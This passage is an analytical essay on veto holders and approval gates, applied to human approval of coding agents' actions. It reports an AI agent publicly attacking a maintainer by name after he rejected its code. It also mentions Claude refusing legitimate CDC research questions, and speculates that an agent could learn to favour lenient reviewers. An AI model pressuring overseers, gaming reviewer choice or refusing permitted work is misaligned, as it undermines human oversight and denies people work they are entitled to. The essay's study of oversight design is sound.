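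They also argue that some of the changes would do little alone. An auditor who is paid more but not back-checked can keep the money and invent the readings. If he is back-checked but not randomly assigned, he still has a reason to be known as lenient, because plants choose whom to hire. And if the plant sets the price, a randomly assigned auditor may not earn enough to cover the cost of the measurements. A company that copies only the cheapest part of the Gujarat reform therefore can't count on 80% fewer false approvals.

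### When the verdict decides the pay

The effect of tying a reviewer's pay to her verdict is easier to isolate in a laboratory. In *Bribery*, Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016) had pairs of students in San Diego write jokes and a third student, the referee, choose the better one. The winner got $10. Each writer could put up to $5 in the envelope with the joke. In one version, the referee kept the money from the winner's envelope and returned the loser's. In the other, she kept the money from both envelopes whoever won. Each version had 20 referees, who each judged two rounds.

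Independent raters later judged the same jokes without knowing about the money. The results below for the better joke include only pairs where the raters clearly preferred one.

| What the referee kept | Higher bribe won | Better joke won |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's bribe only | 86% | 57% |
| Both bribes | 64% | 90% |

When the referee kept only the winner's bribe, the better joke won no more often than it would have in a coin toss. When she kept both bribes, she usually picked the better joke, and the larger bribe gave no statistically clear advantage. The joke writers seem to have expected this, because they offered $0.90 on average when she kept both bribes, compared with $2.80 when she kept only the winner's.

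Gneezy and colleagues conclude that greed, rather than a wish to return a favour, distorted the referees' judgment. They repeated the test with 120 shoppers at a market in Shillong, India, who tasted two pineapples and said which was tastier. When the sellers paid nothing, 77.5% of shoppers chose the better pineapple. When shoppers could keep only the chosen seller's money, and the seller of the worse pineapple offered twice as much, 35% chose the better one. When they kept both payments, 67.5% did.

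The engineer's pay should therefore be the same whether she approves or refuses. If the company wants to share the savings from deleted data, it can pay the bonus to the whole department, including people who never see a request. A higher salary is not a substitute. In another version of the joke experiment, referees who kept only the winner's bribe began with $20 instead of $5, and the higher bribe still won 88% of the time.

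Clear standards may also help. When the referees judged a test with countable right answers, the better performer won 83% of the time, even though the referee kept only the winner's bribe. It is easier to hold an approver to "no customer has read these records since March" than to "these records look obsolete". When judging jokes, referees could also persuade themselves. The quality scores from those who kept only the winner's bribe barely tracked the independent raters' scores, while the scores from those who kept both bribes tracked them fairly well. An engineer with a stake in approving may sincerely believe that the deletion is safe, so asking her to certify that she has no doubts won't reveal the problem.

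Even in a version with no jokes to judge, where the referee picked a winner and kept both bribes, whoever paid the higher bribe won 94% of the time. So a gift may influence an engineer choosing between two requests that look equally good. The experiment used small sums and had no punishment for taking bribes, so it does not show how people behave when their jobs are at risk.

### Ten thousand signatures a month

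Flat pay does not help much if an employer wants approvals and measures its staff by how fast they produce them. In about half of American states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. The court often relies on an affidavit, in which an employee swears that she has personal knowledge of the loan records and that the borrower owes the money. If she finds a mistake, she can refuse to sign, and the case has to wait. Her veto protects the borrower and the court, although she works for the company that wants the home.

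In 2010, lawyers for borrowers publicised sworn testimony from some of these employees. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage signed roughly 10,000 affidavits and other foreclosure documents a month, which left about a minute for each even if he did nothing else at work. He testified that he knew little about an affidavit's contents beyond the borrower's name and the figures. At JPMorgan Chase, eight managers together signed about 18,000 documents a month. The press called the practice robo-signing.

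The signers had reason to approve even without a bribe. They worked for mortgage servicers, which collect payments for the investors who own the loans. A servicer often has to advance money to the investors while a borrower is behind, and Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company, could charge servicers for slow foreclosures. A signer who read every file would have created a backlog that her managers would have noticed at once. If she signed a false statement, it harmed a family she had never met, and usually nobody found out.

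The banks said that most of the borrowers were behind on their payments. That may well be true, but the signature was supposed to be the evidence for it, and a court cannot use a signature that appears on every document to identify the cases that contain mistakes.

GMAC halted evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large servicers soon paused foreclosures too. In February 2012 the five largest servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which covered robo-signing and other abuses. About $1.5 billion of it went to people who had lost their homes, around $1,480 each. The settlement required signers to review the records themselves and barred servicers from paying bonuses that rewarded speed over care. An independent monitor oversaw compliance, partly by testing samples of loan files. Those terms resemble two of the changes in Gujarat,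 but the signers still worked for the servicers and so still depended on them.

### The developer who wants the task finished

A developer who approves a coding agent's commands is in a similar position, even though the agent offers her nothing. She gave it the task, and approving its commands gets the work done. If she refuses, she has to explain what she wants instead, wait for another attempt, or do the job herself. She and the agent share the reward from the start, so nobody needs to arrange a side payment.

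Suppose approving a command saves the veto holder $100 worth of time, and her employer gains the same amount. If the command exposes customer data, the employer loses $200,000, and she suffers the equivalent of $5,000 in embarrassment and lost prospects. The employer would want her to refuse if the chance of exposure is above 0.05%, but she gains on average by approving until it reaches about 2%, which is 40 times as high. Neither threshold accounts for what the customers lose.

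The developer's approval is still useful. She knows what she asked for, so she can notice when the agent has misunderstood her, and she will refuse a command that would destroy her own work. Her approval protects least against harm to other people. When a command could delete shared data or send customer records outside the company, the employer needs an approver who gains nothing from the task.

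A colleague may qualify as a reviewer, but not if the developer chooses which colleague. The developer will soon learn who approves quickly, and that colleague may expect quick approvals in return. An agent that picks its own reviewers could also come to favor certain people, if it has learned that requests to them succeed more often. Random assignment prevents this by removing the choice. GitHub already lets teams assign reviewers automatically, by turn or by workload, though members of a small team may still trade approvals.

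A randomly chosen colleague, however, may know little about the system. Duflo and colleagues raise the same problem for financial audits, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A company could likewise assign an engineer to review one team's requests for six months, as long as the team can't choose or replace her.

Checking approvals later helps when a reviewer has no stake in the decision but also no reason to make an effort. The company could have a second engineer re-examine a random fifth of approved requests, using a saved copy of the data and information the first engineer had. Judging the first engineer by the outcome alone would be unfair and uninformative, because most careless approvals do no harm. Like any audit, the check can only make her more careful next time.

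Bad requests may be so rare that a random check seldom finds one. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the principal secretly changes what the monitor is watching and sees whether she reports it. They did not need this in Gujarat because so many plants were over the limit. A company where one request in 200 is dangerous might well need it, and could plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests in each engineer's queue. The second engineer must also be independent of the first. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years.

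### Pressure on volunteer maintainers

Other people can also deliberately make refusing more unpleasant for the veto holder. Much of the software that companies rely on is open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes. Each project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes to accept. A maintainer who refuses a change may have to argue with a stranger after a day's work, while most of the damage from accepting a malicious change happens on other people's computers.

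Lasse Collin worked largely alone to maintain XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. In 2022, several accounts complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and pressed him to let someone else take over. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave more control to a contributor called Jia Tan, who had been sending useful changes since 2021. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many of the machines that installed it.

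Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by chance in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. It had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that most companies run. Many security researchers suspect that the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation as Jia Tan, though nobody has proved this or established who ran the operation. Pressure from those accounts had helped persuade Collin to share his veto with Jia Tan, who could then add the backdoor without Collin's approval.

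An AI agent can apply this kind of pressure with little effort. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, rejected a change submitted by an agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI contributors. Shambaugh did not give in. He could cite a project policy that required a human who understood the code to vouch for each contribution. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in August 2026, a maintainer also refused malicious code.

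Both refusals held, but they are little evidence of how often maintainers give way, because nobody reports it when a maintainer accepts a change to avoid a quarrel. Shambaugh also received wide public sympathy, which later maintainers who face such posts may not get.

Random assignment and flat pay don't help when the only reviewer is an unpaid volunteer. She needs protection when she refuses. The project can issue refusals in its own name, let her refuse without giving reasons, and have someone else handle complaints. Companies that depend on the project can pay for a second maintainer, so that the first can rest without handing her veto to whoever has helped most recently.

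An employee needs similar protection. In Gujarat, a plant under the new system could not dismiss an auditor who reported too much pollution. A company can keep the developer's manager from replacing the engineer who refused the developer's request, or from writing her performance review. It can also leave refusals out of any measure of her productivity.

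## Veto holders who gain by refusing

The protection that lets an engineer veto an agent's action without fear also covers her when she does so for bad reasons. She may want to avoid blame, get something in return for her approval, or serve somebody other than the company. A remedy for one of these motives may not work against another, and the last may not need a remedy, since the veto may exist for that purpose.

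### Blame, bargaining and other people's interests

If the engineer approves a deletion that destroys records the company needed, everyone can see who approved it. If she refuses a harmless one, the company pays for a little more storage and nobody can prove she was wrong. Drug regulators face the same imbalance, because patients harmed by a bad drug can be identified, but the number who died waiting for a good one mostly has to be estimated. This imbalance leads the engineer to accept far less risk than the company would. She may also block a request without formally refusing it, by asking for one more test or passing it to the legal department until somebody gives up.

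A veto holder who wants a concession may have no objection to the action itself. In February 2023 the US senator Tommy Tuberville began blocking the promotion of senior military officers to protest a Pentagon policy that paid the travel costs of service members seeking abortions. He did not object to most of the officers themselves. The Senate normally approves such promotions in batches if no senator objects, so his objection forced it to vote on officers one at a time, which it did for only a few top posts. When he dropped most of his objections that December, more than 400 promotions were waiting and the Pentagon had not changed the policy.

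Economists call this hold-up. The engineer's bargaining power depends on what her refusal costs the company, however safe the deletion is. Suppose the company has promised to erase a former customer's records by Sunday and will owe $50,000 if it is late. On Saturday, if nobody else can approve the deletion, she can ask for anything that costs the company less than $50,000, such as a transfer to a better project. A week earlier, the company could have found another approver, so she could have asked for very little. A company that expects such demands may stop making such promises, so hold-up can do damage even if the engineer never refuses.

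The engineer may also refuse on someone else's behalf. A friend's team might use the old records for a forecasting tool, or the deletion might harm customers who still need them. Either refusal costs the company money. But if the company appointed her to protect its customers, they are the principal, and her job includes refusing deletions that would harm them but not doing favours for a friend.

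When an engineer refuses to approve a deletion, it can help to ask what would change her answer. If she fears blame, she will usually approve once someone senior has signed off. If she is bargaining, she will approve once she gets the transfer she wants. Neither should satisfy her if she is protecting customers, though a safer version of the deletion might. The test is imperfect because an engineer who is bargaining can say she is thinking of the customers.

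### The Thor missiles in Britain

Two governments can each hold a veto over the same weapon to protect different people. Thor was an American nuclear missile with a range of about 1,500 miles, so it could reach Moscow from England but not from the United States. Between 1958 and 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 of them at 20 sites in the east of England, while the United States owned the warheads and kept custody of them.

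A nuclear strike took two keys, the RAF officer's to launch the missile and the American officer's to arm the warhead. The two governments had agreed in February 1958 to decide jointly on any launch, so each officer was there to carry out his own government's decision.

Britain wanted a veto because the missiles made it a target. The Soviet Union would probably have answered a launch from England by attacking England, whoever had ordered the launch, and the British government had to assure Parliament that the Americans could not start a war from British soil on their own. American law barred Washington from handing nuclear weapons to another country, and Washington also did not want to be drawn into a nuclear war that an ally had started.

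The British key existed to protect Britain, so a prime minister who tried to save British cities by refusing to launch would have been using it properly. The refusal would have denied the United States 60 missiles when it most wanted them, and an American planner might have called it obstruction. An American refusal that left Britain without the missiles would also have been proper.

Each veto covered only the Thors. Britain could not stop the United States from launching missiles from American territory, and the United States could not stop British bombers from dropping British bombs. The two governments also had an understanding that they would decide jointly on any use of American bombers based in Britain, but Britain held no key to those bombers and had to rely on the American promise.

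During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the RAF had 59 of the 60 missiles ready to fire. Neither the British nor the American government ordered a launch, so nobody found out how the arrangement would work if they disagreed. The missiles stood above ground and took about 15 minutes to launch, so a Soviet attack could have destroyed them while the two governments were still arguing. Either government could therefore have blocked a launch by taking too long to decide.

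### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, the Pentagon used the word "veto" for a limit that no key enforced. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

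In autumn 2025 the Department wanted Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Department or anyone affiliated with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

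Anthropic refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, denied it a proper hearing, and gone beyond what the first law allowed. The Department could choose its own suppliers, but it could not bar defence contractors from all business with Anthropic, including non-military business.

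The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", while the first is about adversaries. The majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

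The two sides were still in court in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expected the court to agree to the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the second designation remained in force.

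The Department's central argument is that the head of a software company should not make military decisions, because neither voters nor soldiers can remove that person. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law. In February, WFMD quoted the Department's spokesman as saying it had no interest in the excluded uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the law already sets the limits, and a supplier should not add its own.

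Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, also objects on practical grounds to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. An officer planning an operation may not know what Anthropic will count as "autonomous" or "mass", and a disagreement halfway through could lead to deaths. The appeals court considered that fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court gave weight to Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates.

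Anthropic bases its argument partly on what it knows about its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Apart from safety, Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. A company may normally refuse to sell its product for a purpose it thinks wrong, and the customer may go elsewhere. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned that the September ruling would expose American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

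Anthropic's argument about reliability is strongest where the company knows more than its customer, and it will weaken if the model improves. Its argument about democracy would hold even for a perfectly reliable model, but Anthropic has no special expertise on that question, and updating outdated laws is usually Congress's job. The Department's need for certainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

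The Department also seems able to work with some written limits. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The exact wording and who interprets it may matter a great deal.

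Anthropic does not look like a supplier using hold-up. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, which would have given up any leverage the company had. Anthropic had a reputation to protect, so it may have acted partly to avoid blame. But the stated purpose of the limits was to protect people outside the contract: Americans whom the government might watch and anyone an unreliable weapon might kill. Frustrating the Department was therefore not in itself a misuse of the limits. The objection that is harder to answer is that these people never chose Anthropic to protect them and cannot dismiss it.

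### Whether a contract limit is a veto

Anthropic had no veto over military operations, because none had to wait for its approval. The California court found that the limit on the Department's use of Claude was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor directly see how the Department used Claude. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict its technology case by case. The limit resembled Britain's understanding with the United States about American bombers, which rested on agreement, more than its control over the Thor missiles, which could not be launched without a British key.

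The existing contract was the status quo, and the Department needed Anthropic's agreement to change it. Anthropic therefore had a veto in Tsebelis's sense, but only over the terms of sale.

The distinction is less clear when a customer asks about a borderline case. Steptoe reports that the appeals court relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. This seems to conflict with Amodei's statement, but both could be true if Anthropic was answering a question about a plan, not objecting to an operation under way. If the Department refrains from acting whenever Anthropic gives such an answer, the limit works as a consent gate, even though Anthropic can't physically stop anything.

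A model trained to refuse certain requests comes closer to holding a real veto, because it can block a task immediately. The appeals court also cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the one built for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

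### When a likely refusal improves the proposal

The prospect of a refusal can also lead to better proposals. Most models of vetoes take the possible proposals as given. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2023) instead assumes that someone has to develop them and can work to improve their quality, meaning anything that all sides value. If an agent proposes deleting records, quality might include a tested backup and a check that no live program reads the records.

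In their model, a person whose ideal outcome is *x* values a proposal with outcome *y* and quality *q* at

*q* − (*x* − *y*)².

The developer of the proposal spends *α* × *q* in effort to produce the quality. Because *α* is greater than 2, this effort always outweighs what the quality is worth to developers, and they make it only to get a proposal adopted. The effort improves only that proposal, so a veto holder can't keep the quality and demand a different outcome.

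In the earlier example, the company wants to delete 40% of its records, the agent wants to delete them all, and nothing is deleted if the engineer refuses. If *α* is 3, only the agent makes proposals, and the engineer wants to delete a share *v*, then by Hirsch and Shotts's formula the agent does best to request a share of 1/3 + (2/3)*v*, with just enough added quality to get her approval. If she would accept an even larger deletion with no added quality, the agent asks for that instead. A negative *v* means she wants to restore records the company has already deleted.

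| Share the engineer wants deleted | Share the agent deletes | Quality | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |

(Hirsch and Shotts consider only veto holders who reject any change that comes without added quality. The first two rows extend their calculation to more permissive engineers.)

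The company does much better with an engineer who would rather delete nothing than with one who shares its aims, because the agent has to propose a smaller deletion and work carefully to get the stricter engineer's approval. At −0.5, she would demand such high quality that the agent would give up, resulting in deadlock.

The full model has two rival developers on opposite sides, a decision-maker in the centre who picks a proposal, and a veto player on each side. With no vetoes, the developers compete for the decision-maker's support by offering higher-quality proposals, which benefits her. Moderate veto players weaken that competition. Somewhat extreme ones can help her if the status quo is far from the centre, because the developer who dislikes it most will work hard to change it. The other developer often makes no proposal, so a lack of rival proposals does not prove that the process is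 failing.

Deadlock follows when the veto players are too extreme for anyone to satisfy. If the developers stand at a distance *E* from the centre, the veto players at *X* and the status quo at *S*, nobody develops a proposal once

*X* ≥ (*α* × *S* + *E*) / (*α* − 1).

With *α* at 3 and *E* at 1, that happens at 0.5 if the status quo is in the centre and at 0.8 if it is 0.2 away from the centre. People will therefore tolerate a stricter veto holder when they badly want change. They will tolerate less strictness when quality is hard to produce, and once *α* exceeds about 3.7, very extreme veto holders never benefit the decision-maker.

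Hirsch and Shotts apply this model to the US Senate, where 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills. From the 1970s on, as the parties moved further apart, law-making by both parties gave way to proposals from the majority alone, and then to gridlock. This pattern fits the model but isn't a test of it, because many other things changed over those decades and the quality of a law is hard to measure.

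Whether a veto holder accepts a safer proposal depends partly on her motive. An engineer who blocks a deletion because she fears blame may accept it once there is a tested backup, which makes a disaster less likely. An engineer who blocks it because she wants a transfer will not, since no improvement to the deletion gets her the transfer.

### What it costs to limit the veto

When a veto holder keeps refusing for her own reasons, the company can replace her, but it should be careful about punishing her, because her successor will notice and may approve everything. Judge Lin's ruling similarly leaves the Department free to change supplier but not to retaliate.

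The company can also limit the veto itself. The US Constitution limits the president's veto in three ways. The president must return a vetoed bill to Congress with written objections. If he does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill usually becomes law without his signature. And Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, although it has done so for fewer than one veto in 20.

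A deadline stops the engineer from refusing by delay. But if her silence counts as approval after 48 hours, the gate becomes an objection window, which gives no protection while she is away unless a deputy takes over. A deadline can also hurry people into approving. The US Food and Drug Administration has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs since the 1990s, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that the drugs it approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The agency's staff disputed the data. An engineer who fears blame might instead respond to a deadline by refusing everything just before it expires.

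Requiring written reasons makes hold-up awkward, because the engineer can hardly write that she is waiting for a transfer. The agent can also learn what to fix from a reason such as "no tested backup". But if only refusals need a reason, approving becomes easier than refusing, and the company loses refusals based on suspicions she cannot yet explain. Asking for a line of explanation for approvals too removes that bias. The agent will still learn from her reasons what she is willing to accept, and written reasons give critics something to attack when the veto holder is under outside pressure, as a volunteer maintainer might be.

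An appeal lets someone without the engineer's motives reconsider a refusal, but it can be expensive even if that person is competent. Suppose that five of 1,000 deletion requests are bad, and that the engineer refuses four of the bad ones and wrongly refuses 50 good ones. If the company appeals all 54 refusals to a manager who is right 80% of the time, he rescues 40 good deletions worth $1,000 each, or $40,000. On average he also releases 0.8 of a bad deletion, which at $500,000 each costs $400,000. For the appeals to break even, he could release no more than 2% of the bad requests he reviews. If the engineer were so afraid of blame that she refused half the good requests, appeals to the same manager would roughly break even.

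Appeals also tend to favor approval, because the agent's side appeals against refusals and nobody appeals against approvals, though customers could if they learned of a planned deletion in time. Somebody also has to decide what happens while an appeal is pending. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the Washington court declined to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case, so Anthropic stayed excluded for more than five months before it got an answer. Database records should stay in place during an appeal, even if the company holding them then misses a promised erasure date.

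Narrowing the veto leaves the engineer with less to bargain over. But if the company lets her refuse only deletions of live customer data, or only those without a tested backup, it loses her protection against anything it forgot to list. For example, an agent could delete the encryption key, which would make every record unreadable without deleting any of them. Anthropic's limits covered only two uses, but the two sides could still disagree about what counted as those uses.

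An emergency override lets someone act despite a refusal, which helps when an intruder is copying customer records and the engineer won't let anyone touch the server. But the veto then no longer protects the company from whoever can declare an emergency. Overrides can also become routine. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a hospital records system in 2006 and found that staff used its exception procedure too often for it to count as an exception. Staff were prompted for a reason each time, but most of the reasons were too vague to check. The company can limit the damage by allowing overrides only for steps it can reverse. A manager worried about an intruder could then disconnect the server without the engineer's approval, but not delete the database.

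## Whether two vetoes are safer than one

A company that doubts one engineer's judgment or motives can also require a second engineer's approval. This is the *four-eyes principle*, the rule that at least two people must approve an action before it goes ahead. The second engineer can stop a bad request that the first would approve, but may also block a good one. The second approval protects less if both engineers make the same mistakes or want the same things.

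### Approvals in series

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared organisations by how they combine people's errors. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it in turn. A deletion that one engineer and then another must approve works this way.

Suppose each engineer approves 90% of good requests and 20% of bad ones, and they judge independently. If two engineers must both approve, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of good requests and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad ones pass. If three must approve, 72.9% of good requests and 0.8% of bad ones pass. False approvals fall quickly, but the share of good requests refused rises from 10% with one engineer to 19% with two and about 27% with three.

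Now suppose 95% of requests are good and each good one brings a gain of 1. The table gives the average value per request, before counting the reviewers' time, for two sizes of loss from a bad request.

| Approvals needed | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Value if a bad one costs 10 | Value if a bad one costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.450 | −1.550 |
| One engineer | 90% | 20% | 0.755 | 0.355 |
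| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 0.750 | 0.670 |
| All of three | 72.9% | 0.8% | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | 0.761 | 0.041 |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 0.871 | 0.663 |
| Any three of four | 94.8% | 2.7% | 0.887 | 0.832 |

Adding a second veto makes the company slightly worse off when the loss is 10, but nearly doubles the value of the gate when the loss is 50. A third veto adds almost nothing at a loss of 50.

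The test for a single gate extends to this case. As before, let *q* be the share of requests that are bad, *d* the share of those that each engineer stops, *L* the loss from a bad action, *r* the share of good requests that she wrongly refuses and *B* the value of a good one. If *n* engineers already have a veto, one more is worth having, apart from her time, when

*q* × (1 − *d*)ⁿ × *d* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*)ⁿ × *r* × *B*.

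With the figures above, the loss has to exceed 2.4 for the first engineer to be worth adding, 10.7 for the second, 48 for the third and 216 for the fourth. Each threshold is 4.5 times the one before because the earlier engineers have already stopped most of the bad requests, while a new one still refuses a tenth of the good requests that reach her.

For a production database, more than one veto can be worth the cost. The figures used earlier for a single gate assumed that one deletion in 200 is bad and would cost $500,000. On those figures, a second engineer saves $400 per request and costs about $66, including her time. A third saves $80 and costs about $63. A fourth would save only $16, so the company should stop at three. These estimates generously assume that the engineers' mistakes are unrelated.

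Sah and Stiglitz also consider the opposite arrangement, which they call a polyarchy, where one approval is enough. A company can create one by accident if an agent can take a refused request to a second engineer. Either engineer can then approve the request, and at a loss of 50 the gate is worth 0.041 instead of 0.355. The next reviewer therefore has to see any earlier refusal along with the request.

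Voting often does better than adding vetoes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the model to committees that accept a project once a set number of members approve it. They show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but the number required should grow more slowly than the committee. In the table, requiring approval from any three of four engineers yields 0.832 at a loss of 50, well above the results for two or three engineers with a veto each, because one mistaken refusal no longer blocks a good request. However, this rule requires four reviews for every request, and no single engineer can stop a bad deletion that the other three have approved.

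In this model everyone wants the same thing and only their judgments differ. Each reviewer reports only a yes or no, and her error rates don't depend on how many colleagues she has. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that this is a simplification, and that an organisation's structure generally affects how its members decide. An engineer who knows that a colleague will check the request after her may read it less carefully. If each of two engineers lets 45% of bad requests through because she counts on the other, the pair lets through about 20%, the same as one careful engineer working alone.

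### When the second reviewer copies the first

If the second engineer approves whatever the first has approved, the pair passes 90% of good requests and 20% of bad ones. At a loss of 50, the value drops from 0.670 to 0.355, the same as with one engineer, though the company still pays for the second review. If she copies half the time and judges for herself the other half, the pair passes 12% of bad requests and the value is 0.512.

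She can make the same mistakes as the first engineer without copying on purpose. Suppose that one bad request in ten looks harmless on the approval screen to anyone who reads it, and that each engineer wrongly approves one in nine of the rest. Each engineer still approves 20% of bad requests overall, but two in series now approve 11%, rather than the 4% they would approve if their errors were independent. Adding more engineers can't get the figure below 10%. All three of Citibank's approvers misread the same payment screen in this way.

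Anthropic's test of dangerous commands gives a rough check on whether people and software make independent mistakes. Its classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The human testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. They caught six, so the commands the classifier missed were also more likely than average to get past a person.

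The order of review also matters. In the first example, one request in 20 is bad when it reaches the first engineer, but only about one in 87 of those she approves is bad. The second engineer therefore sees long runs of harmless requests, each already approved by a colleague, which encourages her to stop reading them. The company can avoid this by sending every request to both engineers at once and hiding their answers from each other. Reviewing in series saves much work only when the first engineer refuses many requests. Here it takes an average of 1.87 reviews per request, compared with two when both engineers review everything, so reviewing in parallel takes about 7% more effort.

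Giving the two engineers different evidence also helps. One could see the results of a trial run on a copy of the database, and the other a list of the customers who still use the records. They might then disagree more often, and the company would have to accept more refusals.

### Two officials and a bribe

All this concerns honest mistakes. The four-eyes principle is also commonly recommended against corruption, because two people are thought to be harder to bribe than one. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found neither a theoretical analysis of that claim nor traceable evidence for it, and tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich.

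In his game, one player acts as a firm and can send an official a bribe of up to 12 units, each worth five euro cents. The experimenter triples the bribe, on the theory that money means more to a poor official than to a rich firm. If the official rejects it, she keeps only the untripled amount and the rest goes to the public. If she accepts, she can do the firm a favour, which brings the firm 16 units, costs her 4 and costs the public 24. Or she can keep the money and do nothing, which costs the public 4. The "public" was four other participants in some sessions and a donation to Doctors without Borders in others. The instructions avoided mentioning corruption.

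A purely selfish official would take the money and do nothing, so a firm that expected this would never pay. But the same players stayed together for ten rounds, and an official who returned the favour could hope for another bribe.

When two officials decided together, each first chose separately. If they disagreed, they learned of each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange typed messages. If that failed, the computer imposed the choice that blocked the corrupt deal, so either official could stop the deal by refusing to agree to it.

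Splitting a bribe between two officials also leaves each with less, which might reduce corruption regardless of how deciding together affects it. To separate the two effects, Schikora ran one version in which each official in a pair received the full tripled bribe, as a single official did, and another in which the pair shared it.

| Who decided | What each official received | Average bribe | Deals that ended in the corrupt favour |
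|---|---|---|---|
| One official, always facing the same firm | The whole tripled bribe | 3.18 | 25% |
| One official, in a group with two firms and two officials | The whole tripled bribe | 3.16 | 25% |
| Two officials together | The whole tripled bribe each | 3.58 | 47% |
| Two officials together | Half the tripled bribe each | 4.15 | 42% |

The corruption rate rose from 25% with one official to 47% with two, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.034). If officials in pairs had decided independently and behaved like single officials, the rate would have been at most 25%, and about 6% if every deal had been equally tempting. Splitting the bribe seems to have lowered the rate for pairs slightly, from 47% to 42%, but the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.082), and the firms partly offset the split by paying more. Even with the bribe split, as it probably would be outside a laboratory,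 pairs were clearly more corrupt than single officials.

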